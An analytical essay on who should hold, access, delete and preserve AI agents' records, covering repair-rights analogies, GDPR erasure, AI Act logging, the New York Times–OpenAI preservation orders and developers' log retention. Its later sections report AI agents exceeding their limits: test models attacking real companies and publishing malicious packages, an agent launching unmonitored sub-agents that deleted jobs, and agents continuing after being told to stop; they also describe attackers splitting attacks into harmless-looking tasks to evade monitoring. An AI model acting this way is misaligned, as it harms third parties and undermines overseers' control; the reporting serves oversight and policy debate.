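| A household robot with a built-in agent | Sensor readings, commands, faults and movements | What the agent infers about the household |
| The bookkeeper's agent printing an invoice on a connected printer | The print command and the printer's response | The email that the invoice came from |
| The same agent reading email and paying bills | Little or nothing | Memory, conversation history and most of the action log |

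She might argue that her laptop is a connected product. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission has confirmed that smartphones can be, and a laptop isn't very different. Her agent could then count as a "related service", because she added it to the laptop and it gives the laptop new functions. But almost any app would be a related service by that reasoning, and the Act's introduction separates markets for connected products from markets for unrelated software. A court would probably reject the argument if the agent mostly handles email.

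The exclusion of inferences would matter even for the robot. Its owner could get the log of what it did, but not the inferences in its memory that explain why. She would have to use the GDPR's right of access to get any that are personal data.

### Where the comparison holds

The rights described above don't depend on having bought the machine. The Driver Privacy Act protects lessees, and the Data Act protects people who only receive a service. This matters to the bookkeeper because she owns her laptop but only pays for access to the hosted model, so a right limited to buyers would cover little of her agent. The Data Act's introduction justifies access on the ground that the user bears the risks and enjoys the benefits of using the product. That reasoning fits the bookkeeper, who has to answer for the payments her agent makes.

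She depends less on one company than a farmer does, because she can connect her harness to another model and keep her memory file. A farmer can lose part of a crop while waiting for a dealer, and a replacement tractor may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A firm that has kept a year of agent records in a business account is much closer to the farmer's position. The argument for a legal right of access is therefore strongest where the company that supplies the agent also holds the records.

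Lockout is a risk with agents too, as suspended accounts and encrypted reasoning show. The remedy in the Deere case would work reasonably well here. If a developer's support staff can look up which version of a model answered on Monday, what errors the tools returned and whether a filter cut off the answer, the customer should normally be able to as well. Developers can change a hosted model without the customer doing anything, so the version number may be the closest thing an agent has to a fault code. The customer should also be able to show these records to a consultant of her choice.

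Once she has found the fault, she has fewer options for fixing it. She can correct a false account number in memory, tighten the spending limits in her harness or switch to another model. Neither she nor an independent mechanic can repair the model itself while it runs on the developer's servers. The Deere settlement doesn't suggest that she should receive the model's inner workings either, since it gives farmers the means to reinstall Deere's software but no rights to the code. So the right to diagnose carries over to AI agents almost completely, but the right to repair applies only to the parts that the customer controls.

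### Where it breaks down

A tractor can plough a field without sending data to Deere, so its owner could reasonably demand that the data stay on the tractor. The bookkeeper can't demand that of a hosted model, because it has to receive her prompts to answer them. She can ask for her own copy of the records and for limits on how long the company hosting the model keeps its copy.

Agents' records also contain other people's words. A consultant who reads an agent's full history learns about the bookkeeper's clients, whereas a tractor's fault codes only tell a mechanic about parts such as a hydraulic pump. This is a good reason not to copy the Driver Privacy Act and call everything in an agent's log the user's property. The Data Act has a better rule, which lets a user obtain someone else's personal data only with a valid legal basis under the GDPR. In practice, the user should first give the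 consultant the times, tool calls and errors, and add the text of an email only if the fault can't be found without it.

The difference is even clearer when someone sells a device. According to Freshfields, the Commission suggests that the buyer of a second-hand product should receive its historical data, as long as this respects the previous user's rights. That makes sense for a tractor's service history, but the buyer of a second-hand household robot has no good claim to the previous family's conversations.

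One model may serve millions of people, so a single fault can affect all of them in the same week. Tractors and cars have a milder version of this problem, which is why manufacturers recall whole product lines. Someone has to compare records from many customers to notice such a fault. The Driver Privacy Act allows federal investigators and safety researchers to do this if they don't reveal whose car it was, but it doesn't give manufacturers the same access. The comparison with cars therefore supports letting an outside investigator examine records across customers at least as strongly as it supports letting the developer keep them all.

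Misuse is also a bigger problem with agents. A tractor with disabled safety features endangers mainly the people near it, whereas a fraudster's agent could write to thousands of strangers in a day. Developers cite this danger as a reason to keep logs. It may justify giving the developer a copy, but it rarely justifies withholding the records from the user, because a fraudster already knows what he asked his agent to do, and reading its action log would hardly make him more dangerous. There may be exceptions, such as details that would help him get around a filter. A developer that withholds those should have to identify what it is withholding, give its reasons in writing and let the user challenge them before a third party, as the Data Act requires of a manufacturer with a trade secret.

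The people he defrauded would also need the records, and neither he nor the developer may want them to have a complete set. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family were in a similar position because they were not parties to the contract between Tesla and its customer. They could check Tesla's account only because the police had the other copy.

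## Deleting records, and duties to keep or disclose them

A second copy, like the one that helped the plaintiffs against Tesla, is a problem for anyone who wants a record deleted. Suppose the baker moves to a different bookkeeper and asks his old one to forget him. She types "forget the bakery", and her agent replies that it has, but the harness has only removed a line from the memory file.

### One request to forget a client

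To do what he asked, she would have to follow his data to at least seven places:

1. The transcripts on her laptop. Many sessions mention several clients, so she has to delete whole sessions or blank out passages and mark the gaps. A search for "bakery" will miss a message that only says "he's late again".
2. Summaries, including the shortened versions of long conversations and the notes the agent wrote for itself. Some may describe the baker without naming him.
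3. The search index. It stores the text as embeddings, and these can remain after the text has gone. They aren't readable, but software can sometimes reconstruct the text from them, so she should rebuild the index.
4. Backups, including any dated copies of the memory file. Editing every backup is impractical. The usual solution is to let old ones expire and keep a list of deletions to repeat after restoring one, though that list has to identify the baker.
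5. The developer's logs. She can't delete these herself and has to wait up to 30 days, or longer if the developer has flagged something.
6. Tools that received his data, such as the credit-checking service, her email provider and the bank. The GDPR makes her tell recipients about the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but she needs an action log to know who they are.
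7. Any model trained on the data. Under ordinary business terms there shouldn't be one. If she used a consumer plan and allowed training, deleting the chat won't change a model that has already learned from it. Retraining a large model without one baker's data would be absurdly expensive, and it is hard to verify that a model has "unlearned" something.

RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging an agent's stored memory once nobody needs it. If she encrypted each client's records with a separate key, destroying the baker's key would make every encrypted copy of the baker's records unreadable, including the backups. This would not affect text the agent had already sent elsewhere.

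### The Workday study

Someone who deletes a conversation may not know that a summary of it exists. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study from the software company Workday, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took 500 chat histories from a benchmark for long-term memory and hid three random codes in each, in sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". A model couldn't plausibly guess such a code, so an agent that repeated one must have got it from its memory.

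The researchers varied three design settings:

- how far the software compresses what it stores (raw messages, key facts, or one sentence per session);
- how many stored pieces it loads into a prompt (one, three or six);
- what it deletes when the user asks it to forget.

They then tried to extract the codes by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who needed a dump of its memory. They also measured how often the agent correctly answered ordinary questions about the user.

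With raw messages in memory, an agent running Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 57% of the ordinary questions correctly and revealed 73% of the codes. When the software stored only key facts, the agent answered 52% correctly and revealed 29% of the codes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini showed nearly the same pattern. Loading six pieces of raw messages instead of one raised Gemma's correct answers from 46% to 66%, but it also raised the share of codes revealed to the attacker from 47% to about 90%.

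For deletion, the researchers used 50 histories and measured

forgetting residue = codes the agent still repeats after deletion / codes hidden

separately for raw text and for summaries. The table shows the worse of the two results when the software had extracted key facts.

| What the software did when asked to forget | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Removed the code from the raw text only | 21% | 22% |
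| Also rewrote the summaries from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% |
| Removed the code from every layer | 0% | 0% |
| Replaced the code with a redaction mark in every layer | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, deletion did not reduce leaks from the summaries. The agent revealed the code about 20% of the time, as often as when the software deleted nothing. In the other 80% or so of cases, it wouldn't have revealed the code from a summary anyway, so those cases don't show that deletion worked.

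A fact about the baker would probably survive more often than a code, because summarising tended to drop random strings but mostly kept facts that a model can paraphrase. The test also counted only exact repetition, so it would have missed an agent that deleted "the bakery pays late" and later called the baker an unreliable payer. The researchers didn't examine embeddings or temporary copies. The zeros therefore show that no agent repeated a code, but they don't rule out that some information was left.

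The remedy is fairly simple if the harness records which messages each summary came from, as Ravindran's format for portable memory does. The software can then find the affected summaries and rewrite them. Otherwise, the bookkeeper has to read everything to find them.

### Keeping information out of memory

Another approach is to store less in the first place. In *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 146 people in the United States described 179 occasions when they had told an AI system something and later wanted it forgotten. The researchers sorted these into 15 categories. Some, such as health and beliefs, match the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but others do not, including negative views of oneself, tensions with colleagues and information that could hurt a career. A user might be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in technology, but not that she is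 looking for another job.

A system called FENCE checks messages against the 15 categories before anything reaches memory. All are on by default, and the user can switch any of them off. When a message matches, the assistant can still use it in that conversation, but the conversation adds nothing to memory and disappears after 24 hours unless the user chooses otherwise. In a test on 1,300 messages, the small model that FENCE runs locally found 82% of the categories that human reviewers had marked, and 68% of its matches were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, with a similar share of correct matches.

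Fifteen people compared FENCE with ordinary memory settings. Twelve found FENCE's behaviour easier to understand, and ten trusted it more, but it didn't clearly reduce their effort. With the ordinary settings, only three found the page for managing memory without help. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation, which would leave any summary in place.

FENCE would suit the bookkeeper less well, because one of its categories is financial information and an agent that kept none of it couldn't do her accounts. One participant noticed that the label "personal identifying" could make users think only of their own data, which wouldn't help the baker. FENCE also excludes whole conversations, so one sentence about his health would keep an hour of useful work out of memory. It still sends protected messages to Google's hosted model to get an answer, and Xu and colleagues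 treat what the provider does with those messages as out of scope.

### Erasure under the GDPR

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. The baker can use it if the bookkeeper no longer needs the data, if she processed it unlawfully, if she relied on his consent and he withdraws it, or if he objects and she has no overriding reason to continue. She normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

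The exceptions let her keep data that EU or national law requires her to keep, or that she needs to bring or defend a legal claim. Other exceptions protect free expression, public health, archiving and research. She should delete the guess that he pays late, but tax law will usually make her keep his invoices for years. If he still owes her €600, she can also keep the evidence she would need to sue him.

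Article 18 offers an option between keeping and deleting data, called restriction, in which the controller stores the data but mostly stops using it. The baker can ask for this while they argue about whether a note is accurate, or if he needs the records for his own legal claim and doesn't want her to destroy them. For an agent, restriction would mean moving the records to where the harness can't load them into a prompt.

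### The AI Act's duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act creates an opposing duty to keep records. High-risk AI systems must log events automatically. The provider, who puts the system on the market, and the deployer must each keep the logs "under their control" for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Paying invoices isn't a high-risk use, but using the agent to assess the baker's personal creditworthiness might be. The bookkeeper might then count as the agent's provider as well as its deployer, because the Act treats someone who adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use as its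 provider.

The phrase "under their control" limits each party's duty to the part of the record it holds. The bookkeeper would have to keep the action log on her laptop, but not the developer's copy of her prompts. The company that trained the model might have no duty under these provisions, because supplying a model isn't the same as providing the high-risk system built with it. OpenClaw's foundation receives no prompts, so it would have nothing to keep. Every party could therefore comply without anyone holding a complete record.

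In American litigation, parties must produce documents in their "possession, custody, or control", which usually includes documents they have a legal right to obtain. This phrase is ambiguous when one party stores a log and another decides what happens to it. According to a court filing by the New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the company said it didn't have possession, custody, or control of ChatGPT Enterprise logs. OpenAI stores those logs on its servers, but its customers' administrators decide how long to keep them.

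The AI Act is probably best read to mean that a log is under the control of whoever can decide whether to delete it, which may be more than one party. If control meant only physical storage, a firm with a business account could say the developer was responsible for its logs, while the developer deleted them on the firm's instructions.

If the baker asks for erasure four months after a high-risk credit decision, the bookkeeper can refuse to delete the log because EU law requires her to keep it. That requirement does not justify leaving the decision in the agent's working memory.

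### The New York Times and OpenAI

A court can impose much broader duties than these. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced the articles, but OpenAI was deleting some logs under its normal policies and at users' request.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was overseeing *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, the company still hadn't said it would do this without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered it to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested their deletion or privacy laws required it. The order imposed a legal hold, which is a duty to keep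 records that their holder would normally destroy.

The judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The suspicion was reasonable because someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might well delete the chat. OpenAI later searched some of its logs as part of a court-ordered exercise on the lost evidence, but the result is redacted in the public version of the plaintiffs' filing.

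According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. OpenAI had no data to preserve for customers with zero data retention. If the bookkeeper had been an ordinary API customer that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep her prompts about the baker, who had no part in the lawsuit and no account. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately, and only a small legal and security team could access it.

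In October 2025, the two sides agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had preserved up to then, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and it had to keep preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts. Excluding the European data fits the GDPR, which lets a company refuse erasure because of a legal duty only if the duty comes from EU or national law. OpenAI could still have tried to rely on the GDPR's separate exception for legal claims.

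Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes a separate dispute over logs that OpenAI still had. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations. They accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search those conversations itself and hand over only the ones that involved the plaintiffs' work. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

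The judges reasoned that even conversations unrelated to the news could matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, an exception in US copyright law. They thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting use of the data protected users well enough. OpenAI cited an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but Judge Stein replied that ChatGPT users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily. The distinction is fair, but a person who asks a chatbot about a divorce has not volunteered the conversation for use in a copyright case. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI complains that Judge Wang and the Times also relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case.

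OpenAI's alternative would have revealed fewer private chats, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's search. The news plaintiffs now say they were right to distrust it, alleging that OpenAI repeatedly told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it had tools to do so.

Removing identifying details also proved difficult. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January. Redacting enough to reassure every user may remove everything relevant to the case.

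The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Users who deleted a chat in time therefore kept it from the plaintiffs. News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI had to replace more than a million sampled conversations because it kept deleting conversations while the preservation order was in force. Where users had requested those deletions, OpenAI would have violated the court order by keeping its promise to them.

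In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations filed a motion for sanctions, asking the court to assume that the logs would have shown substantial copying of their articles and to stop OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations in its defence. OpenAI answered in August that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

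On 2 November 2026 the court had yet to decide whether training on the articles was fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's list of developments in the case includes no decision on sanctions, but it also omits the March order.

### United States v. Heppner

Users may hope that legal confidentiality protects what they tell an AI system about a dispute. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or provide legal advice, and the work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation.

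Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a federal criminal case, used the consumer version of Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The FBI later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the conversations, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). His lawyer argued that Heppner had used information from his lawyers, had written the prompts to get their legal advice, and had then shared the results with them.

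Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, held that neither protection applied. He found that the conversations weren't confidential and that Heppner hadn't acted at his lawyers' direction, according to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026). On confidentiality, the judge pointed to Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to collect users' prompts, train on them and disclose them to the authorities. A developer's terms on retention and use can therefore affect a user's position in court even if nobody at the company reads the chat.

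Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the ruling to mean that using AI automatically ends privilege, because the judge applied the ordinary tests to particular facts. A business account with a promise of confidentiality, or a lawyer's instruction to use the tool, might change the result.

AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs that ruling with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which reached the opposite result on work product. In *Warner*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make Warner, who was representing herself, hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. The two rulings can be reconciled. Disclosure to almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but work product usually loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to. Warner was also acting as her own lawyer, whereas Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him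 to use Claude.

The government found Heppner's chats on his own devices, as Manatt's *Clicking “Ask AI” Can Nix Privilege, Court Warns* notes, so it didn't need Anthropic's copy. Holding the chats himself didn't protect him from a search warrant. If the bookkeeper asks her agent whether she is liable for the €4,000 payment to the fraudster, the answer on her laptop could also become evidence, at least in an American court, because zero data retention would remove only the developer's copy.

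### Whether a right to delete can be sound

A deletion right can't guarantee that a record will be deleted if a court can order its holder to keep it. An absolute right would be worse, because the party with the most to hide could delete the evidence as soon as a dispute began.

The right to delete records is still worth having, because a legal hold can preserve only what exists when it begins. OpenAI, for example, couldn't preserve chats it had already erased. Short default retention is therefore more reliable than a delete button, which people have to remember to use before anyone sues. Deletion also has to cover the summaries, since a court can demand those too.

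During a hold, whoever holds the records should use them only for the case, much as the GDPR limits the use of restricted data. OpenAI's separate store for preserved chats came close to this. The 2025 order was too broad. The court could have tested whether deleted chats contained more copying than others by requiring a random sample of them with identifying details removed, instead of keeping everyone's for over four months. A hold should also expire on a set date unless a judge extends it, and the company should tell affected users that the chats they delete are temporarily being kept.

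Moving the records to the user's machine would transfer to her the duty to preserve them. If the printer threatens to sue, the bookkeeper has to switch off any automatic deletion of transcripts and stop her harness from rewriting the memory file. A court might still be able to reach the records in a case against the developer. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether this is possible when the logs are on a customer's servers. The answer may again depend on who controls the logs.

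The bookkeeper can tell the baker what she has deleted, which invoices she has to keep and until when, and which companies may still have a copy, but she can't honestly tell him that every record of him is gone.

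## Why developers want to keep the logs

The developer's copy is one of the hardest for the bookkeeper to remove. Zero data retention would mostly prevent that copy from existing, but in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew it for its most capable models. The company argued that it has to compare requests over several weeks to catch people who use those models to attack others. OpenAI accepts part of the reasoning. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

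1. Some serious misuse and misbehaviour shows only when someone looks at several requests together.
2. Nobody can do that unless somebody has kept the requests.
3. The developer is well placed to look, because it sees many customers' traffic and knows how its model tends to fail.
4. Some deployers can't look for themselves, and others don't want to.

Anthropic concluded that it should keep the prompts and outputs for a while and scan them. The premises support scanning by the developer but don't quite establish that the developer has to do it, because the "somebody" who scans could be the customer.

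OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters an example of the first premise, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A person asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from the company's own technician, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

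The case for keeping logs is weaker when the aim is to detect an agent's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that continues to act after the user has told it to stop. A developer could often detect that without keeping anything, because a harness like Codex resends the conversation with every request, so the developer receives the order to stop and the later actions together. Keeping logs matters more when the evidence is spread over separate conversations or accounts.

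### How weak clues add up

Suppose that for every 100,000 ordinary accounts there is one that belongs to an attacker. An account sends a request that an attacker is 1.5 times as likely to send as an ordinary customer, perhaps a question about how a security product detects intruders. If each such request is independent evidence, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are

odds after n requests = (1 / 100,000) × 1.5ⁿ

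| Requests of this kind | Odds that the account belongs to an attacker |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 to 67,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 1,700 |
| 20 | 1 to 30 |
| 30 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 40 | 111 to 1 |

One request is almost no evidence that an account belongs to an attacker, but after thirty, it more likely than not does. If the attacker spreads the thirty requests over six accounts and nobody connects them, the odds that any one of those accounts belongs to an attacker stay at about 1 to 13,000.

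Real requests are rarely independent. If someone asks ten questions and rewords each of them twice, the thirty requests may provide only ten independent pieces of evidence, and the odds are back at 1 to 1,700. Rewording adds evidence when it is itself suspicious, as when someone sends hundreds of versions of a request that the model has refused.

A single innocent job can also explain all thirty requests. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a paid security tester who is as likely as an attacker to send such requests. Testers then outnumber attackers by about 100 to 1, so no number of these requests can raise the odds that the account belongs to an attacker above roughly 1 to 100. To tell the two apart, the developer needs other evidence, such as whether the person has permission to run security tests, and the customer usually knows more about that than the developer does.

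A developer could add up clues without keeping the text, by storing one running score per account and deleting the prompts. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results even under zero data retention. But with only a score, the developer can't tell whether two requests were versions of the same question, or rescan the prompts with a better classifier.

Anthropic has needed old transcripts to check for misuse. For about eleven months, raters hired by outside vendors to evaluate its models' answers used the models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology content. The setting that disabled blocking also stopped flags from being recorded, so Anthropic had no classifier scores to check. It could still review the transcripts it had kept from some 133 million exchanges. A classifier flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse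 in them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's own report.

### Misuse in customers' traffic

In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. A model summarised each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and analysts saw descriptions of the groups, with small groups left out to protect individuals. Clio helped uncover a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation had broken the company's rules. Clio limited who could read the conversations, but Anthropic still had to store them.

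More serious cases followed. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data and extort victims, in a scheme that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. That November it described an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used the AI to carry out much of the attack. The group had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time.

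Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that many kinds of attackers were working in this way by September 2026. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage automated much of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. In another, a criminal found a way into one AI company's systems, then tried similar methods on about 30 others in four days.

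The cases involving stolen API keys are the best evidence for the developer's position. An API key lets software use a model on a customer's account and at the customer's expense. One group of criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. If a thief used the bookkeeper's key from his own computer, her harness would record nothing, because his prompts would never pass through it. She might notice a larger bill, but only the developer would have received the prompts.

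The hacker also mixed his requests with those of the keys' rightful owners, which makes detection harder. Suppose the account with thirty suspicious requests also sends thirty that are slightly more typical of ordinary customers, each with a ratio of 0.9. A scanner that multiplies all the ratios together would lower the odds from 1.9:1 to about 1:12. It has to separate the two streams first, which it can't do from a total alone.

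*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company has seen attackers use stolen credentials against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several cases only by looking across many requests over time. This directly supports keeping logs, though "several" is vague and the company chose which cases to publish.

The September report gives much less support to the decision to override zero data retention. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, its cases didn't involve the models that the 30-day rule covers, so they show what developers can catch with ordinary logs. Measuring what the new rule added would require knowing how many attackers used accounts with zero data retention, either as customers or with stolen keys. The newest models are nearly absent from the cases, which could mean that their safeguards work or that attackers found the other models good enough.

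### Misbehaviour in the developer's own tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

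Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the evaluation's fictional company, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

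The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic had the transcripts but only began searching them for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. By the next day, Anthropic had found all three incidents. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

The company found the behaviour in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A firm that gives its agent a few hundred tasks a year would probably never see a fault that rare, which is a good reason for someone to compare many runs. But these runs were tests of attacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a customer's agent would do the same. The company also found the behaviour in its own test records, without using any customer's data.

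A developer can keep transcripts and still miss what is in them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The company had cited its monitoring as a reason to think it would notice a badly misbehaving model, but thezvi (2026) replies in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't noticed these incidents until it went looking. A developer that wants customers to give up zero data retention should therefore be able to show that it reviews the logs it keeps.

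Without logs, a developer may be unable to tell what an agent was trying to do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident inside the company in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers, and the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

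The same blog describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which ran one security challenge 122 times in July. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. The institute reported this before Anthropic had reviewed the transcripts, so a capable outsider with its own records can also find misbehaviour.

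### Whether customers could look instead

Most customers are less able to review logs than a government institute. The bookkeeper lacks the training and time to search her transcripts for signs of an attack, and she has no other firm's transcripts to compare them with. If a fraudster sent the same false account number to forty bookkeepers, each agent would see one email that looked like an ordinary message from a supplier. A developer that served all forty could notice that they were about to pay the same account. Some deployers also won't look for misuse or report it because they are using their own agents to commit fraud.

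Large banks are better able to look for misuse themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that enterprises have long monitored their own staff for insider threats. Large banks are also the kind of customer that arranges zero data retention, so the claim that deployers can't look for themselves is weakest for many of the firms the June rule affected. But a bank still can't see other customers' traffic, or prompts that a thief sends from elsewhere with the bank's key.

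Developers can also miss evidence of an attack. The criminal who attacked AI companies obtained keys to several providers' models from one victim. Someone who divides an attack among several models leaves only part of the evidence with each developer, and if the attacker runs a downloadable model on their own hardware, no developer receives any.

### The 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is restricted to approved partners. From that day, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for both on every platform that offered them. GitHub (2026) told users of its coding assistant that Fable 5 was the only Claude model there with such a requirement.

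Most customers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention agreements, including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that the rule overrode those agreements for that traffic, so these organisations could avoid retention only by staying with other models.

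According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of the company's staff can read the retained data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it through a controlled route, for example when an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access. The 30-day limit has the same exceptions as Anthropic's ordinary retention, for flagged content and legal duties.

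Thirty days is a sensible retention period if the published cases are a guide. It would cover all of the three-week attack that used a stolen key and nearly all of the month-long campaign. An attacker could wait more than a month between steps, but that would slow the attack.

On 10 June Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, out of concern for customers' data and confidential information. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The foundation requires zero data retention from every provider it tests, because part of its test is private and a developer that held the questions could train on them.

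But the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe endorsed the rule in statements that Anthropic published with the original announcement. It's hard to tell how many firms stayed away because of retention, since GitHub suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, after Anthropic made an announcement about the model.

In its mid-August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. But it called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. The prediction makes it less likely that the safety argument was a pretext, because a company seeking commercial advantage would be unlikely to choose a rule that drove customers away, but it doesn't show that the rule was necessary.

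OpenAI declined to follow, and on 19 August it promised to keep offering zero data retention, though it agreed that some risks appear only across interactions. It also previewed a customer-controlled way to scan content. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the end of the month, it announced its own customer-held system. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that eligible customers could use the model with zero data retention until that system was ready.

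That concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention was essential. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the option mainly to organisations' internal applications, and the company can withdraw it. Anthropic's classifiers still check each request as it arrives. The company may reasonably have judged that known firms using the model internally pose less risk than its other customers. But a rule based on those differences in risk could have exempted these firms in June.

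### Other uses, breaches and court orders

Once a developer has the logs, it may find other uses for them. According to Forrester, Anthropic has promised not to train new Claude models on the data retained under the June rule or use it for anything except safety. Forrester worries about "potential government visibility" because a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release used the same 30-day period. The match is weak evidence, since sharing a model is different from sharing its customers' prompts.

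The wording of the rule is a better reason for concern. The 9 June text, preserved in a forum post by lebovic in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, allowed staff to read conversations only if a system flagged them for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. Anthropic also promised that reviewers' tools would prevent copying and downloading. A later version gives "potential harm" as one example of a reason for review and omits the promise about the tools. Anthropic could originally keep data beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation, but the later version lets it keep anything its systems have flagged. The company's practice may not have changed, but a customer who relied on the original limits now has weaker ones.

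A contractual limit on what the developer may use the logs for is more effective if the developer can't loosen it alone and an outside auditor checks compliance. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* came out.

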